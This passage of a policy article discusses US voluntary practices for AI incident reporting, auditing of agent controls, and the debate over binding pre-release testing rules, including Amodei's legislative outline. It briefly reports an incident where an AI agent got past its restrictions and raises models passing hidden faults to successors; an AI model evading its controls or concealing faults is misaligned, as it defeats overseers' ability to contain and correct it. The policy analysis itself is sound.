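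Senior leaders decide whether to go ahead with a training run or test, and they can rely on one risk assessment for several runs. After an incident, the company should record its decision to restart and the risk it has accepted, so that an investigator could at least compare the decision with what the company knew at the time.

The agencies also want independent auditors to assess whether companies' procedures for controlling agents and detecting incidents are adequate. This advice is firmer than NIST's unfinished guidelines on misuse, which treated outside auditors as optional. But companies can still decline to have an auditor, and those that have one choose it themselves.

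After an incident, companies should first meet any legal duties and notify everyone affected, including third parties who were not the final target. They should then volunteer details of incidents and near-misses to NIST's testing unit and the NSA, and explain why the agent acted as it did. Finally, they should inform the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The Hugging Face case gives some support to voluntary reporting. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, evaluators it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's silence about its review. But the incident had an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have concealed it. If an agent gets past its restrictions inside a company and staff stop it in time, outsiders will know only if the company tells them. Such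 near-misses are the easiest incidents for a company to conceal, though they are also the ones other developers could learn from with the least harm.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage reporting. The National Law Review notes that the practices do not mention legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate. This is sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, fewer reports may reach the government. The same fear can keep employers from testing their hiring software for bias.

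The practices could still gain some force. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to keep developing the guidance with industry through a standing group that would share lessons and run exercises. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

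### The dispute over binding rules

In July the Congressional Research Service presented Congress with a choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring companies to test some models before release. It cited the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. It also cited a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment, and security testing for frontier models.

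The pressure for rules came partly from inside the industry. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions, which he likened to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

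In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation for the leading developers. The table compares that outline with the order.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Amodei's outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Compulsory for frontier developers |
| Risk assessment by the developer | Not required | Required |
| Who examines the models | Government agencies | Outside testers, and evaluators placed inside the companies |
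| Power to stop the work | None | The government could block risky training |
| Waiting period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one |

The order's 30-day waiting period protects the public from a model that outsiders are about to use. Amodei does not want a general pause, but his waiting period would apply to a model that the company uses to build its successor, possibly before any customer has seen it. A model with hidden faults could pass them on to the next model it helps train, and a review tied to release would come too late to prevent that.

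Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December. The term means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. The larger company could then publicly support strict rules and profit from them.

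The charge is a fair warning about any law a company proposes for its own industry, and Anthropic is one of the largest developers. How far it applies depends on the details. Legislators could exempt small developers from the main duties, as California did. The proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which would be hard to explain if the company cared only about beating smaller rivals. The concern would be greater if a few companies could influence which evaluators the government accepts.

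Voluntary arrangements are also subject to capture. In August the White House briefed a handful of companies on the review without telling their competitors its terms. A published law with a clear size limit would make it easier for a small developer to know whether the rules applied to it.

Supporters of the voluntary approach have better arguments than the one about capture. They argue first that nobody knows which tests to require. A statute that named today's tests could force companies to keep running them after better ones existed, whereas agencies can revise a framework in weeks. BGR, whose analyst was once counsel to Vice President JD Vance, calls the voluntary framework a workable start. The agencies finished it in 60 days, while Congress was still discussing drafts.

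Another argument is competition with China. The order's opening section promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and CBS News attributes the administration's support for rapid development to the belief that the United States must stay ahead. A 90-day wait that bound only American companies would give Chinese developers 90 days to catch up. This is a serious drawback and a reason to seek an agreement that includes China, but it is a weaker reason to leave the most dangerous capabilities untested, since a flawed American model could do damage in the United States whichever country was ahead.

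The Semafor columnist compared AI with early aviation, which became safe through decades of accidents, research and regulation. He acknowledged that people who fear losing control of AI think it is the first technology that society cannot safely learn about in this way. Much of the dispute is about whether they are right. Voluntary reviews leave time to learn which rules work if mistakes with AI will be recoverable, as most plane crashes were for society. But if one mistake could be irreversible, the main flaw in the design is that developers can decline the review.

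The arrangement is also easy to undo because it is voluntary. A later president could cancel Executive Order 14409 as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI, whereas only Congress could repeal a statute.
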